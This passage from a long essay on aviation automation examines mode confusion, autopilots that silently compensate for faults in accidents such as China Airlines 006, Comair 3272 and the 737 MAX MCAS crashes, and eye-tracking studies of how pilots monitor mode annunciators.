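However, seven of the eight pilots who acted had not worked out the cause. They saw that the descent was wrong, took over and meant to investigate afterwards. A pilot can survive a mode error without diagnosing it if there is height to spare and taking over is simple, which it was not at Nagoya.

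We can't infer from the experiment how often airline crews would miss the error. An experimenter made the change, so the pilots had no memory of pressing a wrong button, and they may have trusted the person entering their settings. They were new to the aircraft, and the researchers had drawn their attention outside. The researchers also provided no ground warning, because the Air Inter aircraft had none. But these conditions resemble Strasbourg in several ways, so it is hard to maintain that only an unusually careless crew could have missed the descent.

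Sarter and Woods's runway-change study (2000) avoids one of these weaknesses. The pilots flew a full simulated A320 flight, and the automation itself caused the problem by erasing the altitude limits. Only two of the 18 pilots kept the aircraft within those limits, similar to the two of 12 in the Strasbourg test.

At Strasbourg, a pilot who looked carefully could have spotted the wrong number in the window. After the runway change, everything still on the display was correct, but two indications had vanished. To notice the problem, a pilot busy setting up for a new runway had to remember those indications and realize that they should still be there.

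The pilots also typically failed by omission. They had given a correct command, and the danger came from not intervening afterwards. Sarter and Woods thought such failures were becoming more likely as automation grew more independent and its functions more closely linked, since one entry could change several things. They had designed the scenario to expose such a link, so the result shows that good pilots can fail this way but not how often they do.

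### How common surprises are

Nobody seems to have a good figure for surprises per flight. The surveys of Boeing pilots did not count them, and a larger sample does not solve the problem. A survey by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, published in 1999, covered 1,268 airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region, but it also sampled pilots' views rather than their flights.

The Nagoya accident prompted the broadest review of the 1990s, the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). A team of US and European officials, with university advisers including Woods and Sarter, examined airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. They talked to manufacturers, airlines, pilots' associations and researchers, and read accident and incident reports.

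The team frequently heard about automation surprises, and heard concerns about mode awareness on every aircraft type it examined. This counts against the idea that the problem was just one manufacturer's bad cockpit design. But the team was looking for problems and relied on existing information, so "frequently" describes only how often the subject came up.

Learmount counted the aircraft in the 24 accidents and serious incidents that the team described. Airbus appeared 13 times, Boeing six and McDonnell Douglas three. The most common Airbus problem was mode confusion, most often between the angle and vertical-speed modes, as at Strasbourg. These figures aren't accident rates, so comparing the manufacturers would require knowing how many flights each type had made and how the team chose its cases.

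Some of the 24 involved a hidden target more than a hidden mode. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending into a deep valley near Cali, Colombia, when one of the pilots entered what he took to be the identifier of a beacon on the approach. The computer's naming convention differed from the charts', so it selected another beacon 120 degrees off the aircraft's heading. The autopilot was in the right mode and working as designed, but it turned towards the wrong beacon, and the crew let it turn until the aircraft was heading for high ground.

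Later reviews suggest the problem has lasted. A joint working group of US officials and industry experts, reporting to the FAA in 2013, still found that pilots had trouble selecting and understanding autopilot modes. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) called surprises a continuing and significant safety concern. Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* describes an A320 that was too high on its approach when the autopilot changed mode and adopted an unsuitable descent target. Airbus advised crews how to detect this and began changing the system.

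Accidents are too rare to measure the problem by, so the FAA team wanted airlines to collect what it called precursors, meaning incidents, errors and difficulties in training. Woods and Sarter describe the evidence as a funnel. Crews in simulators have many problems coordinating with the automation. Crews on real flights have them occasionally, mostly without significant consequences. A few near misses and accidents are at the narrow end.

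Because of this, a pilot can sensibly regard automation surprises as a nuisance while an investigator regards them as a serious hazard. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a crew misunderstands the automation on one flight in 500, and that one misunderstanding in 20,000 ends in a crash. A pilot who flies 500 times a year would have about one surprise a year and would almost certainly retire without an accident. An airline industry making 30 million flights a year would lose three aircraft annually.

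### Why most surprises do no harm

The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes an earlier, harmless autopilot incident involving the Strasbourg captain. On 4 December 1991, the captain was descending in another A320, and the autopilot was about to level off, when the descent rate suddenly increased to 5,000 feet per minute. The captain overrode the autopilot and stabilized the aircraft at the correct altitude. The airline and the manufacturer investigated but could only guess that the cause was a change in the wind or the captain's use of the airbrakes.

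Seven weeks later this same pilot failed to stop a slower descent. So a pilot's ability to deal with a surprise can vary from one flight to another. In December the captain saw the unwanted descent and took over, but in January the captain's attention was on lining up with the runway.

Crews had confused the angle and vertical-speed modes before without crashing. Johnson and Pritchett recount a case at Gatwick on 3 July 1988, in which a crew intended a three-degree descent but the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode. The aircraft went well below its proper path and set off its ground-proximity warning, and the pilot abandoned the approach. In June 1990, a distracted crew approaching San Diego made the same mistake and descended well below the permitted altitude. They recognized the error after about ten seconds, pulled up and landed visually.

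The Air Inter crew were flying at night in cloud, so unlike the crew at San Diego, they could not see where they were going. They also had no alarm like the one at Gatwick, because their aircraft carried no ground-proximity warning system.

It carried none because of earlier false alarms, which is relevant to anyone designing alerts. About 95% of the aircraft covered by the international standard had the system by then, according to the FAA. But the French authorities had tested an early version in 1975 and got so many false alarms that they declined to make it compulsory. Air Inter took part in the trials and also decided against it. The equipment later improved, and the airline had begun buying it for its A320s but had not started installing it.

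Height matters as much as any warning. At 3,300 feet per minute, an aircraft loses 1,000 feet in 18 seconds. With 15,000 feet below it, the crew would have over four minutes to notice the descent and discuss its cause. The pilots in the earlier survey whose computer took them down from cruising altitude at 6,000 feet per minute had a difficult few minutes and set off an alert at air traffic control, but the same descent rate close to the ground would have killed them.

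In July 2011 a Thai Airways Boeing 777 descended too low on its approach to Melbourne, and controllers noticed and told the crew to go around. According to Avi-Go, the pilots took about a minute to respond. That would have been too long if the aircraft had been much lower. Australian investigators concluded that the captain had probably experienced an automation surprise after an unexpected change in the aircraft's pitch.

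Harmless surprises are therefore hard to tell from dangerous ones by looking at the automation alone. The autopilot command at Gatwick was practically the same as the one at Strasbourg. An airline that recorded Gatwick as a minor incident because nobody was hurt would have missed a warning three and a half years before the Strasbourg crash.

### Hindsight and the other causes

Someone who knows how a flight ended can easily pick out the moment it went wrong. Woods and Sarter describe reviewers asking how a crew could have missed the critical piece of information. Later events made it critical, but at the time it was one of many things on the displays. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) also discuss how knowing the outcome affects judgments about error.

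People usually make this point in defence of pilots, but it applies equally to critics of automation. A researcher interested in modes will find one in the Strasbourg accident and may treat it as the explanation. Someone interested in crew relations could point instead to the pilots, who had never flown together and hardly spoke. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. A specialist in ground warnings would have an equally convincing explanation.

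The commission warned that its understanding, after nearly two years of work, might differ substantially from what anyone understood at the time. It also explained that some of its recommendations concerned points it had not been able to prove, or that had no direct connection with the accident, because it wanted to resolve any doubt in favor of safety. That is good practice for preventing accidents, but it means we can't cite the commission's proposals for better displays as proof that the displays caused the crash.

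The simulator experiments are less vulnerable to hindsight because the researchers knew what had started the trouble, which the commission never did. Johnson and Pritchett chose the error before the approach began and gave all 12 pilots the same one. Sarter and Woods did the same with the runway change. Most pilots failed in both studies.

Fatigue, training and procedures are more serious alternative explanations. The Asiana crew were probably tired. The Strasbourg crew skipped checks that would very likely have revealed the descent. If the remedy is for pilots to sleep properly and make their call-outs, an airline might prefer to spend its money on that.

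One reply is that mode confusion creates the hazard, and these factors let it continue by weakening the crew's checks. A tired pilot who scans the instruments poorly comes to no harm if the autothrottle is holding the speed. A crew who skip a call-out during a correct descent at 800 feet per minute land normally. Woods and Sarter say more generally that each contributor to such an accident is necessary, but that they are sufficient only together.

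Woods and Sarter argue that the harder or faster a situation becomes, the more monitoring and communicating people must do, so any work needed to manage the automation comes when they are busiest. At Strasbourg, the controller's late directions kept the crew busy while they had to choose between an angle and a vertical speed, which made the mistake both likely and hard to catch.

Researchers still disagree about where to look for a remedy. Dekker distinguishes two approaches in the research on automation surprises. One locates the problem in an individual pilot's thinking and judges it against a norm, such as how a pilot ought to monitor the displays. The other treats understanding as something that the pilots and their equipment build up together. An investigator who takes the first approach will conclude that the crew didn't read "-33" properly, while one who takes the second will also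 examine the window, the shared knob, the busy controller and the silent cockpit.

The FAA team took the second view furthest, arguing that the problems were so closely related that treating one in isolation would fail to make flying fundamentally safer and might even make it less safe. This seems too strong. The rule change after Nagoya fixed one narrow problem, and it is hard to see what was wrong with that. Adding two zeros to the A320's window was also a small, cheap change. Woods and Sarter are closer to right in saying that such repairs can help in small ways but don't deal with the complexity that keeps producing new cases.

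The Strasbourg commission gave the best reason for not leaving the matter to crew discipline. It had no doubt that the pilots had cross-checked poorly, but it also thought that something would disrupt cross-checking again in another cockpit, "whatever the level of training may be".

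## Automation that corrects for trouble without saying so

At Strasbourg the aircraft was descending four times too fast, which the crew could have noticed. Silent compensation can hide that kind of evidence, because the automation corrects for a growing fault without drawing the supervisor's attention to it. For example, if a fault starts to pull the aircraft to one side and the autopilot cancels the pull, the aircraft keeps flying as the crew intended.

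Pilots engage an autopilot to correct for disturbances. Someone who prefers unobtrusive automation could reasonably argue that pilots lose nothing by not knowing about a correction that works. Whether that is true depends on what happens when the autopilot reaches the limit of what it can correct.

### How an autopilot runs out of room

An autopilot can move the controls only within a limited range, called its authority. Engineers often make this range smaller than the pilot's so that a faulty autopilot can do less harm.

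Suppose a fault pushes the right wing down. We can measure the push by how far the control wheel must turn to the left to cancel it. To use invented numbers, the push grows by 4 degrees of wheel each minute, and the autopilot can turn the wheel up to 20 degrees. Then:

uncorrected push = total push − autopilot's correction

The correction equals the total push until that reaches 20 degrees, and stays at 20 degrees from then on.

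| Time | Total push | Autopilot's correction | Uncorrected push | Authority left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4° | 4° | 0° | 80% |
| 3 minutes | 12° | 12° | 0° | 40% |
| 5 minutes | 20° | 20° | 0° | None |
| 6 minutes | 24° | 20° | 4° | None |
| Just after the autopilot disconnects | 24° | 0° | 24° | Not applicable |

A pilot who watches only whether the wings are level sees a normal flight for five minutes, and then the aircraft starts to roll slowly to the right. If the autopilot then disconnects, the uncorrected push jumps from 4 degrees to 24, and the pilot has to deal at once with everything that has built up since the fault began. Woods and Sarter call this a "bumpy transfer of control".

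### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the official US investigation, the outer engine on the right wing failed to speed up with the other three after some turbulence. About a minute and a half later, it flamed out.

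The missing thrust made the aircraft swing and roll to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but this autopilot could not control the rudder. It could only turn the wheel to the left, by at most about 23 degrees.

Just before the flameout, the wheel was 7 degrees to the left, about 30% of the autopilot's authority. About 35 seconds later it was at about 20 degrees, or 87%, and nearly 40 seconds after that it reached the limit of 22.9 degrees. Throughout this time the aircraft stayed in a left bank of about 3 degrees. Then it began to roll right. It was level 15 seconds after the autopilot reached its limit, banked 23 degrees to the right after 50 seconds, and banked 64 degrees after 67 seconds, when the captain disconnected the autopilot.

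The wheel returned to the centre within a few seconds. The 747 rolled onto its back and dived into cloud, where the crew could not tell which way up they were. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud. The dive tore off large parts of the tail and seriously injured two people.

The official timings don't quite support Norman's account, in which this crew was unaware of the developing problem and had too little time to find its cause once the autopilot reached its limit. The flight engineer had told the captain that the engine had failed, but the captain did not know how much the autopilot was correcting for the failure. More than a minute passed between the autopilot reaching its limit and the captain disconnecting it, with the growing bank displayed right next to the airspeed indicator.

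The autopilot's silent compensation explains the first minute after the flameout better than the second. In the second minute, the captain was staring at the falling airspeed. The autopilot was making the loss of speed worse, because holding the wings level without the rudder made the aircraft slip sideways and added drag.

The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. It also wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. If an engine failed with the autopilot on, Boeing's training manual called for pilots to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, then disconnect the autopilot and finish trimming by hand. For a pilot who followed the manual, the wheel showed how much rudder the aircraft needed, but this captain did not regularly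 look at it.

The captain did make mistakes, but the investigators would have preferred the captain to fly by hand, which would have made the growing effort obvious. If pilots have to switch the autopilot off to find out what it is doing, they lose its help just when an engine failure has given them more to do.

### A turned wheel that nobody mentioned

The 747's autopilot turned the pilots' control wheels, so they could see how much it was correcting. Norman found the same thing in a report an airline captain filed with NASA in 1987.

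A three-engined airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer, who managed the aircraft's systems, told the captain that the fuel level in tank 3 was falling even though all three engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent the second officer into the cabin to look at the wing, and only then noticed that the control wheel was "cocked to the right" and asked the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll. The second officer came back and reported a large amount of fuel streaming from the wing. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

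The wheel had been turning slowly in front of two pilots, but neither remarked on it until a fuel gauge gave them a reason to look. Norman stresses that the crew technically had the information they needed. The wheel showed the problem, but no person or system pointed it out.

When Norman later took part in an informal repeat in a simulator, the second officer missed the turned wheel despite having read the report of the original leak. So telling pilots about this kind of fault may not be enough to make them notice it.

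The outcome was much better than on the China Airlines flight because the crew found the fault while the imbalance was still manageable. They found it because a colleague mentioned an odd reading without understanding it, much like the talkative first officer in Norman's thought experiment. They were also lucky to be in an older airliner, with a third crew member whose job included watching the fuel.

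### Ice on the way to Detroit

On 9 January 1997 a Comair Embraer EMB-120, a twin-propeller airliner, crashed while approaching Detroit, killing all 29 people on board. It had picked up ice during its descent. The NTSB had NASA recreate the conditions in an icing tunnel, which produced a rough layer of ice no more than a quarter of an inch thick. The ice was partly translucent, and even observers at the tunnel window often had trouble seeing it.

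The aircraft's performance began to deteriorate four and a half to five minutes before the autopilot disconnected. Throughout that time the pilots were using the autopilot to descend, turn and slow down, and power was changing too, so they had no period of steady flight in which a small change would have stood out.

The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT* describes the flight's last moments, when the aircraft was turning left at 4,000 feet. As the bank passed 23 degrees, the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to stop the bank from steepening, but it kept growing. When it passed 45 degrees, the autopilot disconnected automatically. The aircraft rolled rapidly to 140 degrees, most of the way upside down, and the crew could not recover.

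My invented table understates the severity of this kind of accident because it assumes that a given turn of the wheel always has the same effect. On an iced wing, lowering an aileron (the surface that makes the aircraft roll) can disturb the airflow enough to weaken or even reverse the correction. The Comair autopilot's corrections may have been losing effect as the aircraft needed stronger ones.

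According to the NTSB's *Comair Findings*, the autopilot seemed to be working normally. The investigators concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the extra force needed to hold the bank, realized the aircraft was behaving differently, and sped up or taken other action in time. They thought a warning when the bank first exceeded the range the autopilot was allowed to command might also have helped.

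This is strong evidence that unnoticed automation can be unsafe even when it works. The autopilot did what its designers intended, and this kept the pilots from feeling the force they would otherwise have felt in their hands.

However, the NTSB put most of the blame on the FAA, for weak certification standards and for failing to require safe minimum speeds and better procedures in ice. The airline had told its pilots to wait for a thicker layer of ice before using the de-icing equipment. The pilots had accepted an instruction to slow to 150 knots but did not extend the flaps. In the last three seconds before the autopilot disconnected, the right engine was also producing more power than the left. In simulations where power was added earlier or more evenly, the autopilot stayed connected and the aircraft did not roll over. But the uneven power would not have caused the accident without the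 ice.

The investigators concluded that crews needed to disconnect the autopilot whenever they flew in icing conditions. In March 2001, another Comair EMB-120 flew into icing near West Palm Beach, Florida, with its autopilot on. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, told investigators that the autopilot trimmed the elevator to hold altitude as the speed fell, until the aircraft went out of control. A pilot checking the altitude would have found it correct until shortly before the loss of control.

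### Should the controls move with the autopilot?

In all these aircraft the autopilot moved controls that the pilots could see. On the Airbus A320 the pilots can still see the elevator trim wheels turn. But the sidestick, which replaces the control wheel, stays still while the autopilot flies, and the thrust levers stay still while the automatic thrust system changes the engines' power.

Many pilots disliked this. *The Future Flight Deck*, a discussion paper from the Guild of Air Pilots and Air Navigators and the Royal Aeronautical Society, argued for controls that move. A group made up mostly of pilots wrote it in 1995 and reviewed it ten years later. Pilots can feel moving thrust levers as well as see them. The levers also always match the engines' power, so a pilot can disconnect the automatic system without first lining them up. The group wanted the rudder pedals to move after an engine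 failure so that a pilot could see how much rudder the autopilot was using and take over smoothly. The China Airlines captain could have benefited from that kind of help, although that autopilot did not use the rudder.

The paper also contains the best argument against a moving stick, which is that it may add little if the flight instruments show the correct speed, height and bank. Its pilots admit that most of their colleagues check the autopilot by looking at the instruments as well as the controls. The Guild of Air Pilots and Air Navigators and the Royal Aeronautical Society reply that vital information should reach the pilot by more than one route. That is a good reply in this case because, while the autopilot silently compensates for a fault, the instruments look normal and the controls may be the only place where the fault is visible.

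The machinery that moves the controls can jam, though. In January 2021 a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 crashed into the Java Sea within five minutes of leaving Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. According to the Indonesian investigators' explanation in AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021*, the automation called for less power, but friction or binding in the mechanism kept the right thrust lever from moving back. The left lever moved back further to compensate, leaving the engines unbalanced. A device meant to disconnect the automatic throttle in such a case acted late. According to AIN's *SJ-182 Crash Highlights Throttle Failure and Crew Error* (2022), maintenance logs since 2013 recorded 65 unresolved problems with the system.

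The crew did not respond to the separated levers in front of them. The control wheel may even have been misleading, since it was turned right while the aircraft rolled left. A pilot who glanced at the wheel and not at the attitude display could easily have thought the aircraft was banking right.

Pilots in several aircraft with moving controls failed to notice what those controls were doing. We can't conclude from this that moving controls are useless, because when a crew notices a turned wheel early, there is no accident to investigate. The captain with the fuel leak did eventually notice the wheel, which led directly to the test that confirmed the imbalance.

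It may matter more whether a pilot is holding the control. In both the China Airlines and Comair reports, the investigators expected pilots to detect the trouble by feeling the force or making the correction themselves, not by watching the wheel turn. A pilot who isn't holding the wheel can only see it move, and the cockpit already has many other things to watch.

The pilots' paper is based on experience and judgement, not an experiment. A fair test would give crews the same slowly growing fault in two simulators that differed only in whether the controls moved. It would also compare pilots who kept a hand on the controls with pilots who didn't. Norman's simulator session had a moving wheel but nothing to compare it with.

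### The 737 MAX: a system that pilots were not meant to notice

Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to give the 737 MAX the control feel and pitching behaviour of the previous 737, as Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. When the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. If MCAS worked, pilots would feel no difference from the older aircraft.

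Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It expected the system to operate rarely and pilots to treat any malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a procedure. It also had a commercial reason to play down differences, because it wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and that manuals and training materials therefore lacked information about it.

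MCAS relied on a single sensor, on one side of the aircraft, to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta in October 2018, the left sensor was giving false readings. The captain's control column began to shake as the aircraft left the ground, falsely warning of a stall. Other alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit did not match. MCAS caused none of these warnings, as it was still inactive because the flaps were out.

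The crew then retracted the flaps, a normal step after take-off, and unknowingly armed MCAS, which began to push the nose down. The captain ordered the flaps partly out again, and MCAS stopped. Barshi and colleagues believe the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed there, but somebody raised them again, and the crew had no way to know why that mattered.

Over the next few minutes the captain countered MCAS 21 times with a thumb switch on the control column, without telling the first officer. The column was shaking the whole time, and the captain may not have been fully aware of using the switch. The captain then handed control to the first officer, when the aircraft was correctly trimmed and seemed to be flying properly. When MCAS acted again, the first officer did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

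Norman expected a human pilot to remark on an unusual correction, but this captain apparently compensated without saying so. The first officer got the same kind of bumpy handover that the China Airlines captain had got from an autopilot. Under enough stress, people can evidently fail to report their corrections, just as automation can.

The autopilots in the earlier accidents hid a real fault in the aircraft, whereas MCAS created the danger by correcting for a condition that did not exist.

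Barshi and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to the system not working the way a pilot would think it did. Automatic systems had long been able to move the 737's stabiliser, so a switch under the cockpit floor cut off the electric motor if a pilot moved the column against the stabiliser's motion. If the autopilot wrongly trimmed the nose down, pulling back stopped it. But MCAS was supposed to act while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active, and pulling back no longer stopped the stabiliser.

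A pilot who saw the nose going down could not tell which system was responsible, and so could not predict whether pulling would stop it. The machine's responses seemed random to the pilot, although the designer could predict them completely. Degani's earlier formal method looks for this kind of fault, in which states that look alike respond differently. Barshi and colleagues suggest that designers could have found the conflict before the aircraft flew by drawing up the two models side by side, and then dealt with it through a prominent indication, an alert or training.

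Training alone would not have been enough. In March 2019 the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. By then Boeing and the FAA had told airlines about the danger, and the crew supposedly knew how to disable the system. They switched off the electric trim motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

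Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020 after Boeing rewrote the software. MCAS now compares the sensors on both sides and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the wing's angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. The manuals now describe it, and pilots practise handling its failure in a simulator.

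Most of the software changes limit what MCAS can do. A pilot on a normal flight still isn't meant to notice it. That seems sensible, and it suggests that the original system was dangerous partly because of its secrecy and partly because it had enough power to crash the aircraft.

### When a silent correction does no harm

Automation on every jet flight makes necessary corrections without announcing them. Airliners with swept-back wings tend to swing from side to side while rolling, and a device called a yaw damper stops this with small movements of the rudder. Before the engine trouble on the China Airlines flight, the automatic throttles were moving back and forth to hold the speed in turbulence. No pilot would want an announcement of each of these movements. Woods and Sarter similarly point out that a sound played whenever the automation is trimming the aircraft could easily give the crew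 too much information.

A yaw damper can usually move the rudder only a little, so if it fails, a pilot can overcome most of what it does. The original MCAS, by contrast, could act repeatedly, with each action adding to the previous ones.

The direction of the corrections also matters. Turbulence pushes an aircraft both ways, so the yaw damper's movements roughly cancel out and it rarely stays near its limit for long. A dead engine, a leaking tank or ice on a wing tends to push the aircraft steadily in one direction. If the autopilot has been holding the wheel to the left for a minute and is turning it further, the crew has good reason to want to know, even while the wings are level.

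What a person will have to do if the correction stops also matters. A pilot who loses the yaw damper has an aircraft that wallows but still flies, and usually has time to slow down or descend. The Comair pilots took over an aircraft that was already banked past 45 degrees and rolling further. When nobody has to take over, as with the computer in Norman's CD player, the user doesn't need to know how much the machine is correcting.

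The same autopilot can spend thousands of hours making small corrections that interest no one, then use up the last of its authority in one minute. Under these standards, we therefore can't simply sort equipment into systems that should stay in the background and systems that should not. Woods and Sarter want crews to know when automation is struggling, approaching the end of its range, or competing with a pilot or another system for the same control surface. On the China Airlines flight, the share of its range that the autopilot was using was simple to calculate as the wheel angle divided by 22.9 degrees. It had reached 87% while the aircraft was still flying almost level.

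## Whether pilots take in what the mode display shows

A gauge showing that the China Airlines 747's autopilot had used 87% of its range would have helped the captain only if he had looked at it, noticed that the reading was unusual and understood what would happen at 100%. Pilots have to do the same with the labels on the mode annunciator. To find out how often they do this, researchers have recorded where pilots look in simulators.

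### Available data and observable states

Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data from observability. Data are available if they are anywhere in the cockpit, in any form. Observability is higher the less mental work a person must do to understand the data, so it depends on the pilot and the moment as well as on the display.

On a Boeing 777, for example, a pilot may have to combine three mode labels to work out whether the automation is controlling the airspeed, which the Asiana crew at San Francisco needed to know. The autothrottle label "SPD" means that the autothrottle is holding the speed. With "HOLD" or "THR", the autothrottle is engaged but not holding the speed, so the pilot has to read the pitch label to see whether the elevator is controlling it instead. If so, the pilot must also check a third label to make sure that the autopilot is engaged.

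Woods and Sarter test observability by asking whether displays help people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. The 777's labels do badly on this test. A pilot who suspects that nothing is controlling the speed can confirm it by reading the labels, but one who doesn't has little reason to read them. The moving map is a better model because a pilot who glances at it to check the distance to the next turn may also see that the route ahead bends the wrong way.

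*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes a Boeing 737 captain's December 2007 report to NASA of a typical failure. The aircraft was turning to an assigned heading when it hit turbulence from another aircraft's wake. The roll mode changed from heading select, which would have ended the turn at that heading, to control wheel steering, which did not. Neither pilot realized they had flown past the heading until a controller corrected them, and the aircraft went about 70 degrees off course. The crew had already selected the mode they wanted, so they had no reason to reread its label.

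### A simulated flight with false labels

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) studied how pilots use the mode labels throughout a flight. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400, each flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. An experimenter sat in the other pilot's seat, and someone in another room acted as air traffic control. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded what they did, and tested their knowledge of the automation afterwards. Mumaw had described this set-up in the same London talk that presented Boeing's training programme.

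Sarter (2024) summarizes the results in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the FAA. The pilots spent 31% of their time looking at the primary flight display and 25% at the map. They spent 2.5%, or about a minute and a half per hour, looking at the mode labels, which are part of the primary display. Glances at the labels lasted 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other instruments on that display. In an earlier Airbus A340 study by Huettig and colleagues, pilots spent 4.7% of their looking time on the labels.

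Airspeed and altitude can change continuously, while a mode label may stay the same for several minutes, so it makes sense for pilots to look at the label less. These figures alone therefore don't show that the pilots were doing anything wrong. To test whether the pilots looked at the label enough, the researchers had to include something for them to notice.

Researchers replaced a label three times during the flight, once in the climb and twice in the descent, with one that did not belong in that phase of flight. The aircraft flew as before, so a pilot could detect the change only by reading the label. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at each false label. Only one pilot, early in the descent, noticed anything wrong.

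A pilot could have noticed an odd label but decided not to mention it because the aircraft was flying correctly. The researchers could not have distinguished that pilot from one who hadn't noticed the label. But another event in the same flight involved a real mode with practical consequences.

During cruise, the pilots had to enter a new cruising altitude in the flight management computer. This put the autopilot into a mode labelled "VNAV ALT", in which it would not begin the programmed descent by itself. To start the descent on time, pilots had to take an extra step to return to "VNAV PTH", the mode that follows the planned vertical path.

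Mumaw and Billman (2023) report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots had the right mode by the time the descent should have begun. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the "VNAV ALT" label but done nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft stayed level were surprised and could not explain why it had not descended, much like the airline pilots who had told Sarter and Woods about descents that failed to start.

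### Not looking, not noticing and not understanding

Seven of the 16 pilots apparently never looked at the wrong label. Something that drew their eyes to it might have helped them.

It would have been less help to the nine who did look. Some may have seen "VNAV" and not taken in the letters after it, an easy mistake when several labels start the same way. Others may have read the whole label without knowing that in this mode the aircraft would not descend. Mumaw and Billman allow for both explanations. A more distinctive label would help pilots who misread it, but those who misunderstood it would need better training or a label that described what the aircraft was going to do.

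Some evidence suggests that pilots read the mode labels only superficially. In an experiment by Diez and colleagues (2001), which Sarter reviews, five Boeing 777 pilots flew a desktop simulator of the 747-400. The researchers interrupted them six times per flight to ask what the instruments had been showing. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed, engine power and position quite accurately. They could say whether some mode was engaged but not which one, especially for the vertical navigation modes. They had tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the labels they remembered than at those they forgot. These results are suggestive at best, because there were only five pilots and they were working on a different aircraft from their own.

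Accidents provide clearer examples of pilots failing to understand the mode. The crews at Bangalore and Nagoya had named the mode aloud, so a brighter label would not have given them any new information.

After testing their pilots' knowledge, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens concluded that gaps in understanding and low observability had both contributed to the failures in the 747. The two are hard to separate completely, because a pilot who doesn't know that a mode matters has less reason to look for it, and one who rarely notices it gets fewer chances to learn what it does.

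### How many mode changes crews check

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) counted how often pilots checked the mode labels after a mode change. Twelve professional pilots took part in one-hour simulated flights from Amsterdam to London with Boeing 737 displays. According to Sarter's summary, the mode changed 418 times over 12 flights, or about 35 times a flight. Pilots commanded 247 of the changes, and the automation made the other 171 by itself.

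The pilots looked at the labels within 10 seconds of 47% of the changes, and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%. They never visually checked the remaining 40%. Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether a pilot or the automation had made the change. Checking still matters after a change the pilot commanded, because it is how the pilot confirms that the machine accepted the command.

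Boeing researchers had reached a similar number by 2004. In a paper that Rosenkrans quotes, they wrote that pilots did not detect 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, even though a green box briefly highlighted each one on the display. Björklund and colleagues, however, counted changes that pilots did not look at, while Boeing estimated how many they did not detect. The 747 pilots showed that someone can look at a label without detecting anything.

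Some crews look much more often. Dill and Young (2015) tracked ten airline crews flying approaches in a NASA simulator. The pilot flying looked at the mode labels once every 9.5 seconds on average, and the pilot monitoring once every 4.1 seconds. At that rate a change could hardly go unseen for 20 seconds. But these approaches included unexpected weather, conflicting instructions and equipment failures, which probably made the crews more watchful. Pilots on a long, uneventful cruise may behave more like the ones flying to London.

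An airliner has two pilots, so one can catch what the other misses. In Björklund and colleagues' study, the pilot flying checked 56% of the changes on the mode display and the pilot monitoring checked 65%. If the two pilots missed changes independently, both would miss about 15% of them (0.44 × 0.35).

That is probably too optimistic, because the two pilots tend to look at the same things. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked where both pilots looked in 17 Boeing 737 crews, who swapped roles between flights. The monitoring pilot's gaze followed a similar pattern to the flying pilot's instead of covering what the flying pilot missed. Some of the airline pilots and trainers Sarter interviewed defended this, arguing that at a critical moment, such as abandoning a landing at 50 feet, both pilots should watch the same instruments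 in case one is slow to react. This is sensible for pitch and power at 50 feet, but during the rest of the flight it means that one pilot is unlikely to catch a mode label the other has missed.

### Reading the labels aloud

Many airlines require pilots to call out mode changes. A call-out makes a pilot read the label and gives the other pilot a chance to object. Woods and Sarter wrote that simple instructions to look closely at the labels or call out changes were generally ineffective. Björklund and colleagues studied call-outs and eye movements. They found that crews kept track of the autopilot in various ways and relied little on the labels, according to Li, White and colleagues (2016) in *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes*.

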